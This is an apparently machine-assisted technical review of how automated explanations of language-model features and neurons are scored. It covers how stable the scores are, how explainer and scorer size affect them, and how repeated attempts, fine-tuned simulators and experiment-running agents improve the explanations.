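| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal scoring measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict the activating texts. The embedding score takes little compute, but it agrees only weakly with people's judgments, which suggests that researchers who used it to discard bad explanations would also lose some good ones.

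The first three correlations are high enough to show that the scores capture something people recognize, but too low for a score to replace a person's judgment of a single explanation. With only 81 explanations, the margin of error around 0.69 runs from about 0.55 to 0.79, so fuzzing's lead is uncertain. The raters judged how well an explanation fit the text in front of them, and a rater could well give "stop" a high rating for a text containing "don't stop". Agreement with people therefore does not rule out the bias towards broad explanations.

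Scores also differ between methods in predictable ways. On a set of 800 explanations, fuzzing scores correlated most closely with simulation scores, because both methods depend on picking out the right tokens. Detection scores correlated less closely. An explanation that names a common word but not the context it must appear in can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

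### How much scores depend on the pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues wanted to know whether a feature would keep its score if someone else tested it. They used SAEs for two models, the very small Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, and sampled around 250 active features from each. They calculated simulation, detection and fuzzing scores, and purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations all come from texts that express the concept in the explanation.

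They then changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They took texts from four collections: two of general web text (the Pile and C4), one of Wikipedia articles and one of computer code from GitHub. Within the Pile, they drew ten texts at random, five times, from the 100 that activated each feature most strongly. They had two models of similar ability, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, explain the same features. Finally, they reworded each explanation three times without changing its meaning. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

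To measure stability they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much the same feature's score changes from one run to the next. If every feature gets the same score each time, this variance is zero and the ICC is 1. If one feature's scores vary as much as the scores of different features, the ICC is near zero, and a feature's score on one run does not predict its score on the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and an ICC of 0.75 or higher is good. Each cell of the table gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

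| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation made little difference to its simulation or detection score. On Apertus, roughly nine of the ten best features stayed in the top ten. But on each of simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw of texts overlapped with the ten best on another only about as much as two random sets would. Two random sets of ten from some 240 features share, on average, less than half a feature. A researcher who picks the ten best-explained features for closer study may therefore be choosing more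 or less at random.

The ranking by simulation score changed completely even between the Pile and C4, which are similar text collections. Low stability is easier to excuse between collections that differ more, since a feature that responds to program code should do badly on Wikipedia.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types of SAE and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each choice. The type of SAE accounted for at most 3 percent, except for detection on Apertus, where it reached 15 percent. For simulation, the draw alone accounted for about half. These percentages leave out the differences between features. The comparison also favors the pipeline, because it counts as four choices and the type of SAE counts as one. Even so, in most cases the draw alone or the text collection alone accounted for many times more variation than the type of SAE. Scores from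 two papers that test different SAEs with different pipelines therefore can't show which SAE is easier to explain.

Some of the instability comes from this set-up. Detection used ten activating texts and ten others, so one changed verdict moves a feature's score by 0.05. Within each draw on Pythia, the standard deviation of the scores across features was only about 0.06. Paulo and colleagues use 100 texts of each kind when they compare methods, which should cut this noise to about a third. Simulation here uses one value per text, not one per token, so it is a cruder test than OpenAI's. The fuzzing scores on Pythia averaged between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above chance. When almost every feature scores near 0.55, a second run has few real differences to reproduce. This may be why fuzzing looks so unreliable here even though it agreed best with people.

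### Good scores without the explanation

A pipeline can also give the same score every time for the wrong reason. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) looked for clues to the right answers in the test texts. Its main source was Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their explanations and scores.

In the site's fuzzing tests, the software marks only the more strongly active tokens in an activating text. In a non-activating text, it marks as many tokens as are active at all in a typical activating text. The wrong examples therefore carry more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that rejects a text if it has the number of marks that the wrong examples have, and accepts it otherwise. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, this rule scored 0.969 without any access to the explanations, while the language models that had read them scored 0.838. The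 rule has to be told that number in advance, but a version that looks only at the marks still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of tests for a Gemma model, the second version had no clear advantage. (Neuronpedia does not keep the marks, so Chen recreated them with what appears to be the same code.)

OpenAI's original data contain a different clue, because the files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. Chen predicted that every token in those five would be active and every other token inactive. This scored 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the excerpts, so the comparison shows only how little its predictions for individual tokens added.

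The language models do not seem to have relied on the number of marks either. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that right and wrong examples had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, while the average score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed by only 0.001. Despite the clues, one can still test whether a scorer uses the explanation. On new texts cut at random positions, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the best result a rule can get without the explanation. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is much less impressive when such a rule gets 0.97 than when it is compared with the usual chance level of 0.5.

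Explanations can also score high when there is little to understand. Chen cites two studies from 2026, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by Heap and colleagues and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by Korznikov and colleagues. They found that SAEs for language models with random weights, or SAEs with random feature directions, score close to ordinary ones. This is probably because even an untrained model produces different activations for different words. A unit in such a model can respond to one particular word, and if the explanation names that word, the high score is accurate even though the explanation describes nothing the model learned. Intervention scores may do better, since Paulo and colleagues found that they were clearly higher for a trained SAE than for one with random weights.

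### Comparing averages

The best argument for scores is that researchers mostly use them to compare averages over many units, where chance errors in individual scores largely cancel out. Paulo and colleagues suggest using averages to detect poor-quality dictionaries. Van der Ben and colleagues' results partly support this. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on all five draws, even though the ranking of the features hardly carried over from one draw to the next.

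The average simulation score, however, ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. With about 240 features, chance errors in individual scores should shift the average by only about 0.02, so something must have affected most of the features at once. Adding more features would not remove such an error, which cancels out only when both sides of a comparison use the same texts, scorer and prompts.

Chen's results give the defence some further support. Paulo and colleagues reported a fuzzing advantage of 0.03 for a dictionary of 131,000 features over one of 16,000, and removing the clues in the marks changed that gap by only 0.004. In a separate test with Jev, the ranking of 49 features on Neuronpedia's texts had a correlation of 0.73 with their ranking on texts without the position clue. Chen concludes that published rankings have not been shown to be wrong. However, the test was not very sensitive. When Chen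 planted a clue on purpose, the test failed to detect it in all 200 trials.

Van der Ben and colleagues also want to keep the scores, because no other method yet covers millions of features. They recommend repeating a test on several random draws, and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap between top features is less than twice what chance would produce. Dictionaries are harder to compare reliably than explainers, because two dictionaries contain different features and researchers can compare only their overall distributions of scores. Two explainers can be tested on the same features and the same texts, which removes much of the noise from the comparison.

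## Do larger explainers write better explanations?

OpenAI compared explainers of different ability in its 2023 study of GPT-2 XL. The average simulation score rose as the explainer became more capable, but GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Atkinson and Feucht describe the rise as slow. OpenAI's announcement gives no scores for individual explainers, so readers can't tell from it how large the rise was.

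OpenAI also varied the size of the simulator and found that larger simulators made better predictions from an explanation, though not as good as a person's. A larger model can therefore raise scores either by writing better explanations or by predicting more accurately from a given explanation.

Most of the evidence is about more capable explainers, and size is only one reason a model might be more capable. The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes, though Atkinson and Feucht repeat an outside estimate of about 1.75 trillion parameters for GPT-4. Meta publishes the sizes of its open Llama models, but the comparisons below mix versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which differ in training as well as size.

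### Three models and a person

Paulo and colleagues had three models explain features of Gemma 2 9B, and a person also explained 100 features. They tested each explanation on 100 texts that activate the feature, spread evenly over ten levels of activation, and 100 that don't. The table gives each explainer's median score, with the reported range for the middle half of the features in brackets. The bottom row gives the scores for explanations taken from other features.

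| Writer | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 (0.28–0.32) | 0.75 (0.65–0.85) | 0.75 (0.68–0.84) | 0.70 (0.58–0.81) |
| Llama 70B | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.67 (0.57–0.80) |
| Llama 8B | 0.26 (0.23–0.30) | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.64 (0.54–0.75) |
| Human | 0.36 (0.32–0.39) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.75 (0.66–0.85) | 0.71 (0.62–0.81) |
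| Random explanation | −0.02 (−0.02–0.00) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

The smallest model achieves most of the improvement over a random explanation. On fuzzing, Llama 8B scores 0.19 above the random explanation and Llama 70B scores 0.25 above it, so Llama 8B achieves three-quarters of the larger model's improvement with about a ninth of the parameters. On simulation, it achieves 90 percent of that improvement. Moving from Llama 70B to Claude raises the detection and simulation scores by 0.01 and the embedding score by 0.03, but lowers the fuzzing score by 0.01.

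Fuzzing scores vary much more between features than between these explainer models. With Llama 70B as the explainer, the middle half of the scores runs from 0.67 to 0.86, a spread of 0.19, which is about three times the gap between the two Llama models.

Despite the wide spread in scores, the gap between the Llama models is unlikely to be due to chance. The test set had a little over 500 features, which gives each model's median a margin of error of roughly 0.015. The Llama models differ by 0.06, well outside that margin, but Llama 70B and Claude differ by only 0.01, which is inside it. The person's median is based on only 100 features, so its margin is about 0.035. The fuzzing scores are therefore consistent with the person writing slightly better or slightly worse explanations than Llama 70B.

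The person has a clear lead on simulation, with a gap of 0.06 to Claude, compared with 0.04 between Claude and Llama 8B. The ranges in the simulation column look too narrow to cover the middle half of the features, since Paulo and colleagues describe individual features with simulation scores of 0.04, 0.19 and 0.73. The ranges may be margins of error for the medians. If so, the human range only just touches those of the two stronger models, and the lead is probably real.

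This agrees with OpenAI's 2023 result, which also relied on simulation. Simulation works token by token, so its scores can reflect details of an explanation that make no difference to a yes-or-no judgment about a whole text. Models now explain features as well as people do when the explanations are scored by fuzzing or detection, but not when they are scored by simulation.

### The scorer's share of the gain

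Paulo and colleagues also changed the scorer while keeping the explanations the same.

| Scorer | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) |
| Llama 70B | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) |
| Llama 8B | 0.26 (0.25–0.31) | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) |

Replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B raises the median score by 0.06 on fuzzing, 0.04 on detection and 0.03 on simulation, whether the model is used as the scorer or the explainer. On simulation, moving from Llama 70B to Claude adds another 0.04 when Claude is the scorer but only 0.01 when it is the explainer. If both models are upgraded at once, higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the explanations have improved.

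A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Let a be the share of texts that an explanation would sort correctly if the scorer applied it perfectly, and let q be the share of texts on which the scorer does apply it correctly. The scorer's answer is right when both are right or when two mistakes cancel out. If the mistakes are independent,

score = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

which rearranges to

score − 0.5 = (2q − 1) × (a − 0.5)

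With q = 0.9, a perfect explanation scores only 0.9, and a true difference of 0.10 between two explanations shrinks to 0.08. A weak scorer thus lowers all the scores and pushes them closer together, so a good explainer's advantage looks smaller than it is.

For fuzzing, replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B in either role reduces the lead over 0.5 from 0.26 to 0.20, about 77 percent of its original size. According to the formula, replacing it in both roles would reduce the lead by that proportion twice, giving a score of about 0.65. Going from two small models to two large ones would then raise the score by 0.11, and about half of that gain would not come from better explanations.

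The best-known evidence that a 70-billion-parameter explainer beats an 8-billion one is weaker than it looks, because the fuzzing and detection figures for Llama 8B are identical in the two tables, including both ends of the ranges. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, but both rows could also come from the same run, with Llama 8B as both explainer and scorer. In that case, the gain of 0.06 comes from changing both models, and the larger explainer could account for anything from none to all of it. The simulation rows have the same median but slightly different ranges, so they seem to come from separate runs.

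A scorer's size matters less if researchers only want to rank explanations. EleutherAI found in 2024 that scorers of different sizes gave different scores to the same explanations, but that their scores were correlated. It suggested working out a conversion between the scores. The simplest way to compare explainers is to use the same scorer for all of them.

### Six explainers and one evaluator

Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the standard evaluator in their experiments and compared six explainers. Their method gives four scores, each with a maximum of 1:

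- **Clarity** tests whether the description is precise enough to produce activating text. The evaluator writes new texts from the description, and the score is |2P − 1|, where P is the chance that one of these texts activates the unit more strongly than an ordinary text does.
- **Responsiveness** uses the same formula on existing texts, which the evaluator has sorted by whether they express the concept.
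- **Purity** again measures whether the strongest activations all come from texts that express the concept.
- **Faithfulness** measures how much the subject model writes about the concept when researchers alter the unit's activation.

| Explainer | Clarity | Purity | Responsiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
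| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The largest improvement comes between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, but it partly reflects better instruction-following. The 1B model often failed to answer in the fixed format the pipeline expects, so its low scores don't measure how well it recognizes patterns. These failures also show that an explainer needs a minimum level of ability before the pipeline works at all.

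Above that level, the gains are modest but continue to the top of the table. From Llama 8B to GPT-4o, clarity rises by 0.11, purity by 0.07 and responsiveness by 0.05. Faithfulness hardly changes, which is unsurprising because the explainers were given texts that activate a unit but no information about how the unit affects the model's output.

This is better evidence than the Llama 8B row in Paulo and colleagues' table, because the evaluator does not change between the small and large explainers. It suggests that Llama 70B writes better explanations than Llama 8B, by 0.03 or 0.04 on the first three measures.

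Puri and colleagues separately tested how much the evaluator matters. They took the texts that GPT-4o judged to clearly express a concept and counted how often other models agreed. Agreement was 21 percent for the 1B model, 70 percent for the 3B, 86 percent for the 8B and 93 percent for the 70B. GPT-4o mini agreed on 79 percent of these texts, but it had the highest agreement of the models, 93 percent, on texts that GPT-4o judged not to express the concept. The researchers concluded that models smaller than Llama 8B are probably not good enough to evaluate explanations.

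EleutherAI's earlier comparison also found that better models wrote better explanations. Models explained 350 features of GPT-2, and one of the researchers explained 35 by hand, which is too few to rank the researcher against the models. Open models did somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later paper by Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, found no clear advantage for Claude over Llama 70B, but it used a different subject model.

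The last few hundredths of score are expensive. On EleutherAI's 2024 price list, explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 21 times as much as explanations from GPT-4o mini. Puri and colleagues found GPT-4o mini roughly equal to Llama 70B, which Paulo and colleagues found roughly equal to Claude. So a cheaper explainer is the sensible choice for a first pass over millions of features.

### Does the gain level off?

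Paulo and colleagues found that Claude's explanations scored about the same as Llama 70B's, and they suggest that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off. But they note that they developed their prompts with Llama 70B, and that Claude might have written better explanations with prompts designed for it.

Other results make this objection plausible. The simpler prompt layouts of 2023 helped GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, so a change of prompt can narrow or widen the gap between two explainers. When Puri and colleagues increased the number of worked examples in the prompt from none to twenty, clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61, slightly more than the difference between Llama 70B and GPT-4o. A comparison with one shared prompt measures both how good each model is at explaining and how well it suits that prompt.

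The explainers also worked from the same 40 short texts, and even the most capable explainer cannot discover a pattern that depends on context outside those texts. Giving Llama 70B more than 40 texts did not help. Its median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 with 10 texts to 0.76 with 40, then fell to 0.75 with 60. Paulo and colleagues limit this finding to the explainer they used, and a stronger model might benefit more from the extra texts.

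One of their example features responds to food, especially leftovers. When Llama 70B saw texts from the whole range of activations, it missed this and wrote a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing. When it saw only the most strongly activating texts, it described food and leftovers and scored 0.89. The pattern was harder to see in the wider range of texts, but a stronger explainer might have found it. The comparison of explainers gives only medians and ranges, so it doesn't show whether Claude succeeded on features like this one.

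The instructions may also have limited the stronger models. Paulo and colleagues told the explainer to keep its answer short and not to list several possible interpretations. Puri and colleagues asked for "very few words". Such limits make explanations easier to read, but they leave little room for exceptions or second meanings that a stronger model detects.

A stronger explainer may write a more precise explanation without getting a higher score. A weaker explainer might describe the "don't stop" neuron as responding to "stop", and a better one might include the condition. Detection with random non-activating texts would score the two almost equally. Paulo and colleagues suggest using texts that activate similar features instead, and mention earlier work in which many explanations failed to distinguish a feature from its close neighbors.

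Puri and colleagues' results fit this account. Imprecise descriptions lower the clarity score most, because the evaluator has to write activating text from them. GPT-4o leads Llama 70B by 0.07 on clarity but only 0.02 on responsiveness. If scores level off only on tests that ignore precision, explanations may still be improving with explainer size in ways those tests don't measure.

But GPT-4o may also have led on clarity because the evaluator, GPT-4o mini, comes from the same company and may phrase things in similar ways. As an explainer, GPT-4o mini also beat Llama 70B on clarity, by 0.04, while tying with it on responsiveness and purity. A similar bias could affect Paulo and colleagues' comparison, where Llama 70B was both an explainer and the usual scorer. If models are better at using descriptions that they or related models wrote, this could have hidden an advantage for Claude. Neither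 study tested for such an effect.

Some of the levelling may also be real, since Kim and colleagues' experts judged that only 5 to 9 percent of features had a pattern that the explanations missed. Suppose the true figure is 7 percent and finding the pattern raises a feature's score by 0.3. A perfect explainer would then raise the average score by only about 0.02. An improvement that small is easy to overlook, and the median might not change at all, but it could matter a great deal to someone looking for one rare and dangerous feature. The true share could also be higher, since the experts worked quickly.

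The strongest explainers in these comparisons, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by the standards of the field, since both date from 2024. Van der Ben and colleagues published a comparison with a fixed scorer in July 2026, but both of their explainers were small models. None of the comparisons described here tests a frontier explainer from 2025 or 2026 with a fixed scorer. A tie between two models from 2024 is weak evidence about explainers far more capable than either.

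### What a decisive experiment would need

An experiment to settle the question would vary only the explainer. All the explainers would describe the same units from the same texts, under the same length limit. At least three should come from a single family and be trained the same way, so that they differ only in size. Testing recent frontier models from several companies as well would show whether scores keep rising beyond that family.

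A test of whether explainer size matters needs more than one model at each level of ability, because researchers could otherwise mistake one model's peculiarities for an effect of size. Van der Ben and colleagues found that two broadly comparable explainers had similar average detection scores, but the features they explained best differed considerably.

Researchers should tune the prompt separately for each explainer, with equal effort and on units left out of the final test, but keep everything else the same. They could also run all the explainers with one common prompt to see how much of any difference is due to the tuning.

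At least two scorers should grade every explanation, and none should come from the same family as an explainer. If the scorers rank the explainers the same way, the ranking is unlikely to depend on a shared writing style. Adding a small scorer would fill in the combinations missing from Paulo and colleagues' tables, including Llama 8B as both explainer and scorer. The formula above predicts a fuzzing score of about 0.65 for that pair. A result near 0.70 would suggest that the two identical rows came from one run.

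The test texts should include near misses, such as "the bus stop is closed" for the "don't stop" neuron. Otherwise a more precise explanation scores no better than a vaguer one. Some texts should also be long, since a more capable explainer may have its biggest advantage on features that depend on distant context.

Some of the units should have known answers. Atkinson and Feucht describe a 2023 method, SASC, that researchers tested this way. The researchers built artificial units that respond to text according to how closely it matches a chosen phrase, then asked a language model to work out the phrase. It succeeded for 88 percent of the units, and for about 67 percent when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the texts it could draw on. A short description of each such unit exists, so any failure must come from the explainer or the texts. But these units are simpler than real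 features, so strong explainers might all get nearly everything right.

People should both write and judge explanations. Several people should explain the same units as the models, with enough units to keep the margin of error small. For judging, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a low-cost method for crowdworkers to evaluate explanations, using more than just the inputs that activate a neuron most. Using human judges avoids relying on a model as the scorer. It would also show whether large explainers get high scores from large scorers by using wording that means little to a person. OpenAI worried about this in 2023 and confirmed that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, but the models it tested were much weaker than today's.

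Researchers should then compare the explainers feature by feature instead of comparing medians. If two explainers' scores on the same feature typically differ by about 0.1, the average difference over a thousand features has a margin of error of about 0.006, which is small enough to detect an improvement of 0.02. This comparison would also show whether a stronger explainer helps a little on every feature or a lot on a few.

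Such a study need not be expensive. Ten explainers, a thousand features and five random draws of texts per feature would produce 50,000 explanations. At the prices given earlier, scoring each explanation by detection on 100 texts would cost about $300 in total with Llama 70B and up to $6,500 with a frontier model. Tuning ten prompts fairly and finding good near misses would probably be harder than paying for the models. The study might also include the subject model as an explainer, since *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained for the task explained itself better than larger models explained it.

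## Can more work on each explanation replace a larger explainer?

For the price of one explanation from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a researcher could have GPT-4o mini read more texts, reason before answering, make many attempts at an explanation or run experiments on the unit.

### More texts and better texts

Paulo and colleagues found that extra texts helped Llama 70B only up to about 40 per feature. Going from 10 texts to 40 raised the median detection score and the fuzzing score by 0.03 each. The 30 extra texts add 960 tokens per feature, or about $330 per million features at the Llama price worked out earlier.

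The choice of texts mattered about as much as the number of texts. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 when the explainer saw only the most strongly activating texts, and 0.77 when the texts came from the whole range of activations. That gain is two-thirds of the reported gap between Llama 8B and Llama 70B as explainers. It takes almost no extra work if the pipeline keeps some weakly activating texts when it runs the subject model. However, the test is biased toward this choice because its own activating texts also come from the whole range. Explanations written from only the most strongly activating texts were better at ruling out texts that do not activate the feature.

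One feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". When Llama was given only the texts that activated the feature most strongly, its explanation covered only buffers and scored 0.80 on fuzzing. When it was given texts from the whole range of activations, its explanation also covered the other words and scored 0.95. The feature for food and leftovers, however, got a much better explanation from the strongest texts. A pipeline that tried both selections and kept the higher-scoring explanation would get the better result in both cases.

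### Reasoning and revision

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the explainer to reason in writing before it answers, did not help. Paulo and colleagues had Llama 70B list the active words, look for what the texts shared and then write its explanation. The median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76 and the detection score fell by 0.01, while each explanation took much more time and computation. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that a similar prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's scores. Neither of these 2024 models was trained to reason at length, so newer ones might benefit more.

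Revision can give the explainer new facts about the unit, which reasoning alone cannot. In 2023, OpenAI asked GPT-4 to think up possible counterexamples to its own explanation, then revise the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. For the "don't stop" neuron, the explainer could try "the bus stop is closed", find no activation and add the missing condition. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that this raised scores but did not say by how much. Revision takes at least two more calls to the explainer, and the subject model has to process new text for every unit.

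### Many attempts and a cheap judge

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab, use extra computing in a simpler way. A small model writes many descriptions of a neuron, and the pipeline keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. They used this method to describe all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Each neuron needed two descriptions because neurons in this model can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations.

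The researchers split a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text into three equal parts, one for the explainer to read, one for choosing among descriptions and one for the final test. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, in both directions. The researchers varied the prompt to make the descriptions differ, showing 10 to 20 top texts and a different worked example each time.

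Choi and colleagues show five descriptions of a neuron that responds to pieces of words, as in "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". Four scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including one about stability and reliability. The fifth, which listed the word pieces, scored 0.86. A pipeline that generated only one description could easily have stored one of the four low-scoring ones.

Every attempt at a description needs a score, and prompting a large model to simulate activations was too slow and expensive. So Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained it further for one task) to read a description and a text and predict an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. They scored each description on 25 texts, 20 with top activations and 5 chosen at random. Going by their accounts, scoring a million descriptions costs about $230. Simulation with Llama 70B on the same number of texts would cost about 40 times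 as much at Paulo and colleagues' prices, even in the faster version.

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the highest-scoring descriptions. With 50 attempts, the tuned model scored as well as the ordinary one did with about 150. It cost twice as much per token but still saved money because it needed only a third as many attempts. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the tuned model's best descriptions, and it scored slightly higher than the tuned GPT-4o mini.

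The average score of the best description rises quickly over the first few attempts and then levels off. It follows a power law in the number of attempts, k:

score(k) ≈ s − b × k^(−c)

Here s is the ceiling that the score approaches, and the constants b and c set how fast it does so. Each tuned explainer had a higher ceiling than the model whose descriptions it learned from. More attempts by the same model therefore cannot fully replace a better explainer, but training can improve an explainer without making it larger.

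For a human comparison, one of the researchers, who had outscored three other experts in a trial, described 100 neurons. The person could check each description against the simulator and revise it, and wrote about three per neuron. On the final test texts, the tuned GPT-4o mini averaged 0.61 and the person 0.55. The model had 25 attempts per neuron, so the result shows what inexpensive repetition can do but is little evidence of who writes better on a first try. At 3.6 minutes per neuron, the person would need about 27,500 hours to describe every neuron in the model being studied. The pipeline did this for about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron, and three-quarters of that was spent on writing the descriptions.

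These results don't directly show an advantage over a much larger explainer, because the only prompted model in the comparison was GPT-4o mini. The indirect evidence is encouraging. In Paulo and colleagues' test, a person beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.06 on simulation, and here a tuned small model with 25 attempts beat a person by the same margin. But the two tests used different units, people and simulators.

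### Does picking the winner inflate its score?

The highest of many scores is partly due to luck. If 25 descriptions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.10 too high on average, or about 0.13 with 100 descriptions. Quadrupling the number of test texts halves this overestimate.

Testing the winning description on new texts removes this kind of error. Choi and colleagues did this for 100 neurons and found that scores on the new texts differed by 0.04 on average from scores on the texts used for choosing, and were often slightly lower. That difference is small compared with a score of 0.6, but as large as several of the gains in this section. This error doesn't affect the comparison with the person, because both sides' descriptions were chosen on one set of texts and tested on another.

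Testing on new texts does not correct a mistake that the scorer makes every time. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may have learned links between descriptions and activations that no person would recognize. If so, picking the best of 25 descriptions would favor those that rely on such links. Using a different scorer is a better check. When they used a prompted Llama 70B as the simulator, the average scores fell to 0.38 for the model and 0.34 for the person, but most of the model's lead remained.

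Both simulators, however, scored the descriptions mainly on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. This favors broad descriptions, and repeated selection can only strengthen that bias. Based on their pilot experiments, Choi and colleagues called for a score that measures precision, because someone who wants to steer a model needs to know when a neuron stays inactive.

### Agents that run experiments

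*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), by Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues, introduced MAIA, an agent that chooses its own tests to explain neurons in image models. It uses a language model that can also read images and that writes short programs to fetch the images that activate a neuron most, generate or edit others, and measure the neuron's response. In an example from MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased a neuron's response. Photographs of people in bow ties could not have shown whether the neuron responded to the tie, the suit or the face.

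The MAIA researchers found its descriptions comparable to those of human experts who ran their own experiments. MAIA did less well in a later test by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), described in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Crowdworkers marked which images matched each description, and the researchers correlated those marks with the neuron's activations over the full range of images. MAIA's average correlation was 0.12, compared with 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect, which picks a description from a fixed list of concepts, and 0.19 for the best method, which also uses a fixed list. Two of the researchers had developed both fixed-list methods, and the team notes that crowdworkers may favor simple descriptions. The researchers attribute MAIA's result to its focus on the highest activations and to uneven quality across neurons. With GPT-4o, MAIA cost $0.65 per neuron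 for one image model and $1.16 for another.

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that explains SAE features and compared it with a single-pass method that used the same explainer, GPT-5. The agent proposes several explanations, writes a text to test each one, reads the activations, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. Over 12 layers in three subject models, the average simulation score was 0.64 with the single-pass method and 0.71 with the agent. The share of newly written texts that strongly activated the feature rose from 0.30 to 0.59.

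The second gain comes from testing explanations and narrowing them. For one feature, the single-pass explanation was that it responds to negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation and narrowed the explanation to "can't". Ordinary scores miss this kind of precision error. The result is weaker because the study covered only ten features per layer, and because an explanation that names one exact word makes it easy to write an activating text even if the feature also responds to other things. Each turn of the agent took about 26,500 tokens.

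Another agent, in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, tests each explanation on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It revises the explanation four times, then ranks all five versions on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. If all five versions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 percent of the time, so these figures do not show the consistent improvement the paper reports. With the two stronger models, any given revision was about as likely to rank first as the original, and with GPT-4o mini it was less likely. Some explanations did improve a great deal. For example, one first explanation mentioned knowledge of technology and troubleshooting but missed that the texts were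 in informal French.

Repeatedly testing and revising an explanation does not solve the problem of neurons with several meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separates the meanings before describing each one. GPT-4o first writes a long description that keeps every plausible pattern in the texts that activate the neuron most, then breaks it into single conditions. An embedding model groups similar conditions together. For each group, GPT-4o writes eight new versions of the description, and a fine-tuned simulator scores them. The best version goes into the next round, for up to five rounds.

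This refinement raised the average simulation score by 0.05 to 0.10 in each of the 12 layers tested. That result compares one description per group before refinement with the best of about 40 after it. Some of the gain must come from having more attempts, but Liu and colleagues did not compare refinement with 40 independent attempts. They also do not mention scoring the chosen descriptions on texts that were not used to choose them, so luck may account for a few hundredths of the gain.

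Splitting also doesn't always find separate meanings. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to Corvallis, Rolla, Pullman, Stillwater and other American towns with universities, and a single description from the Transluce method covers this well. NeuronScope produced three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and any town in the world, which is far too broad.

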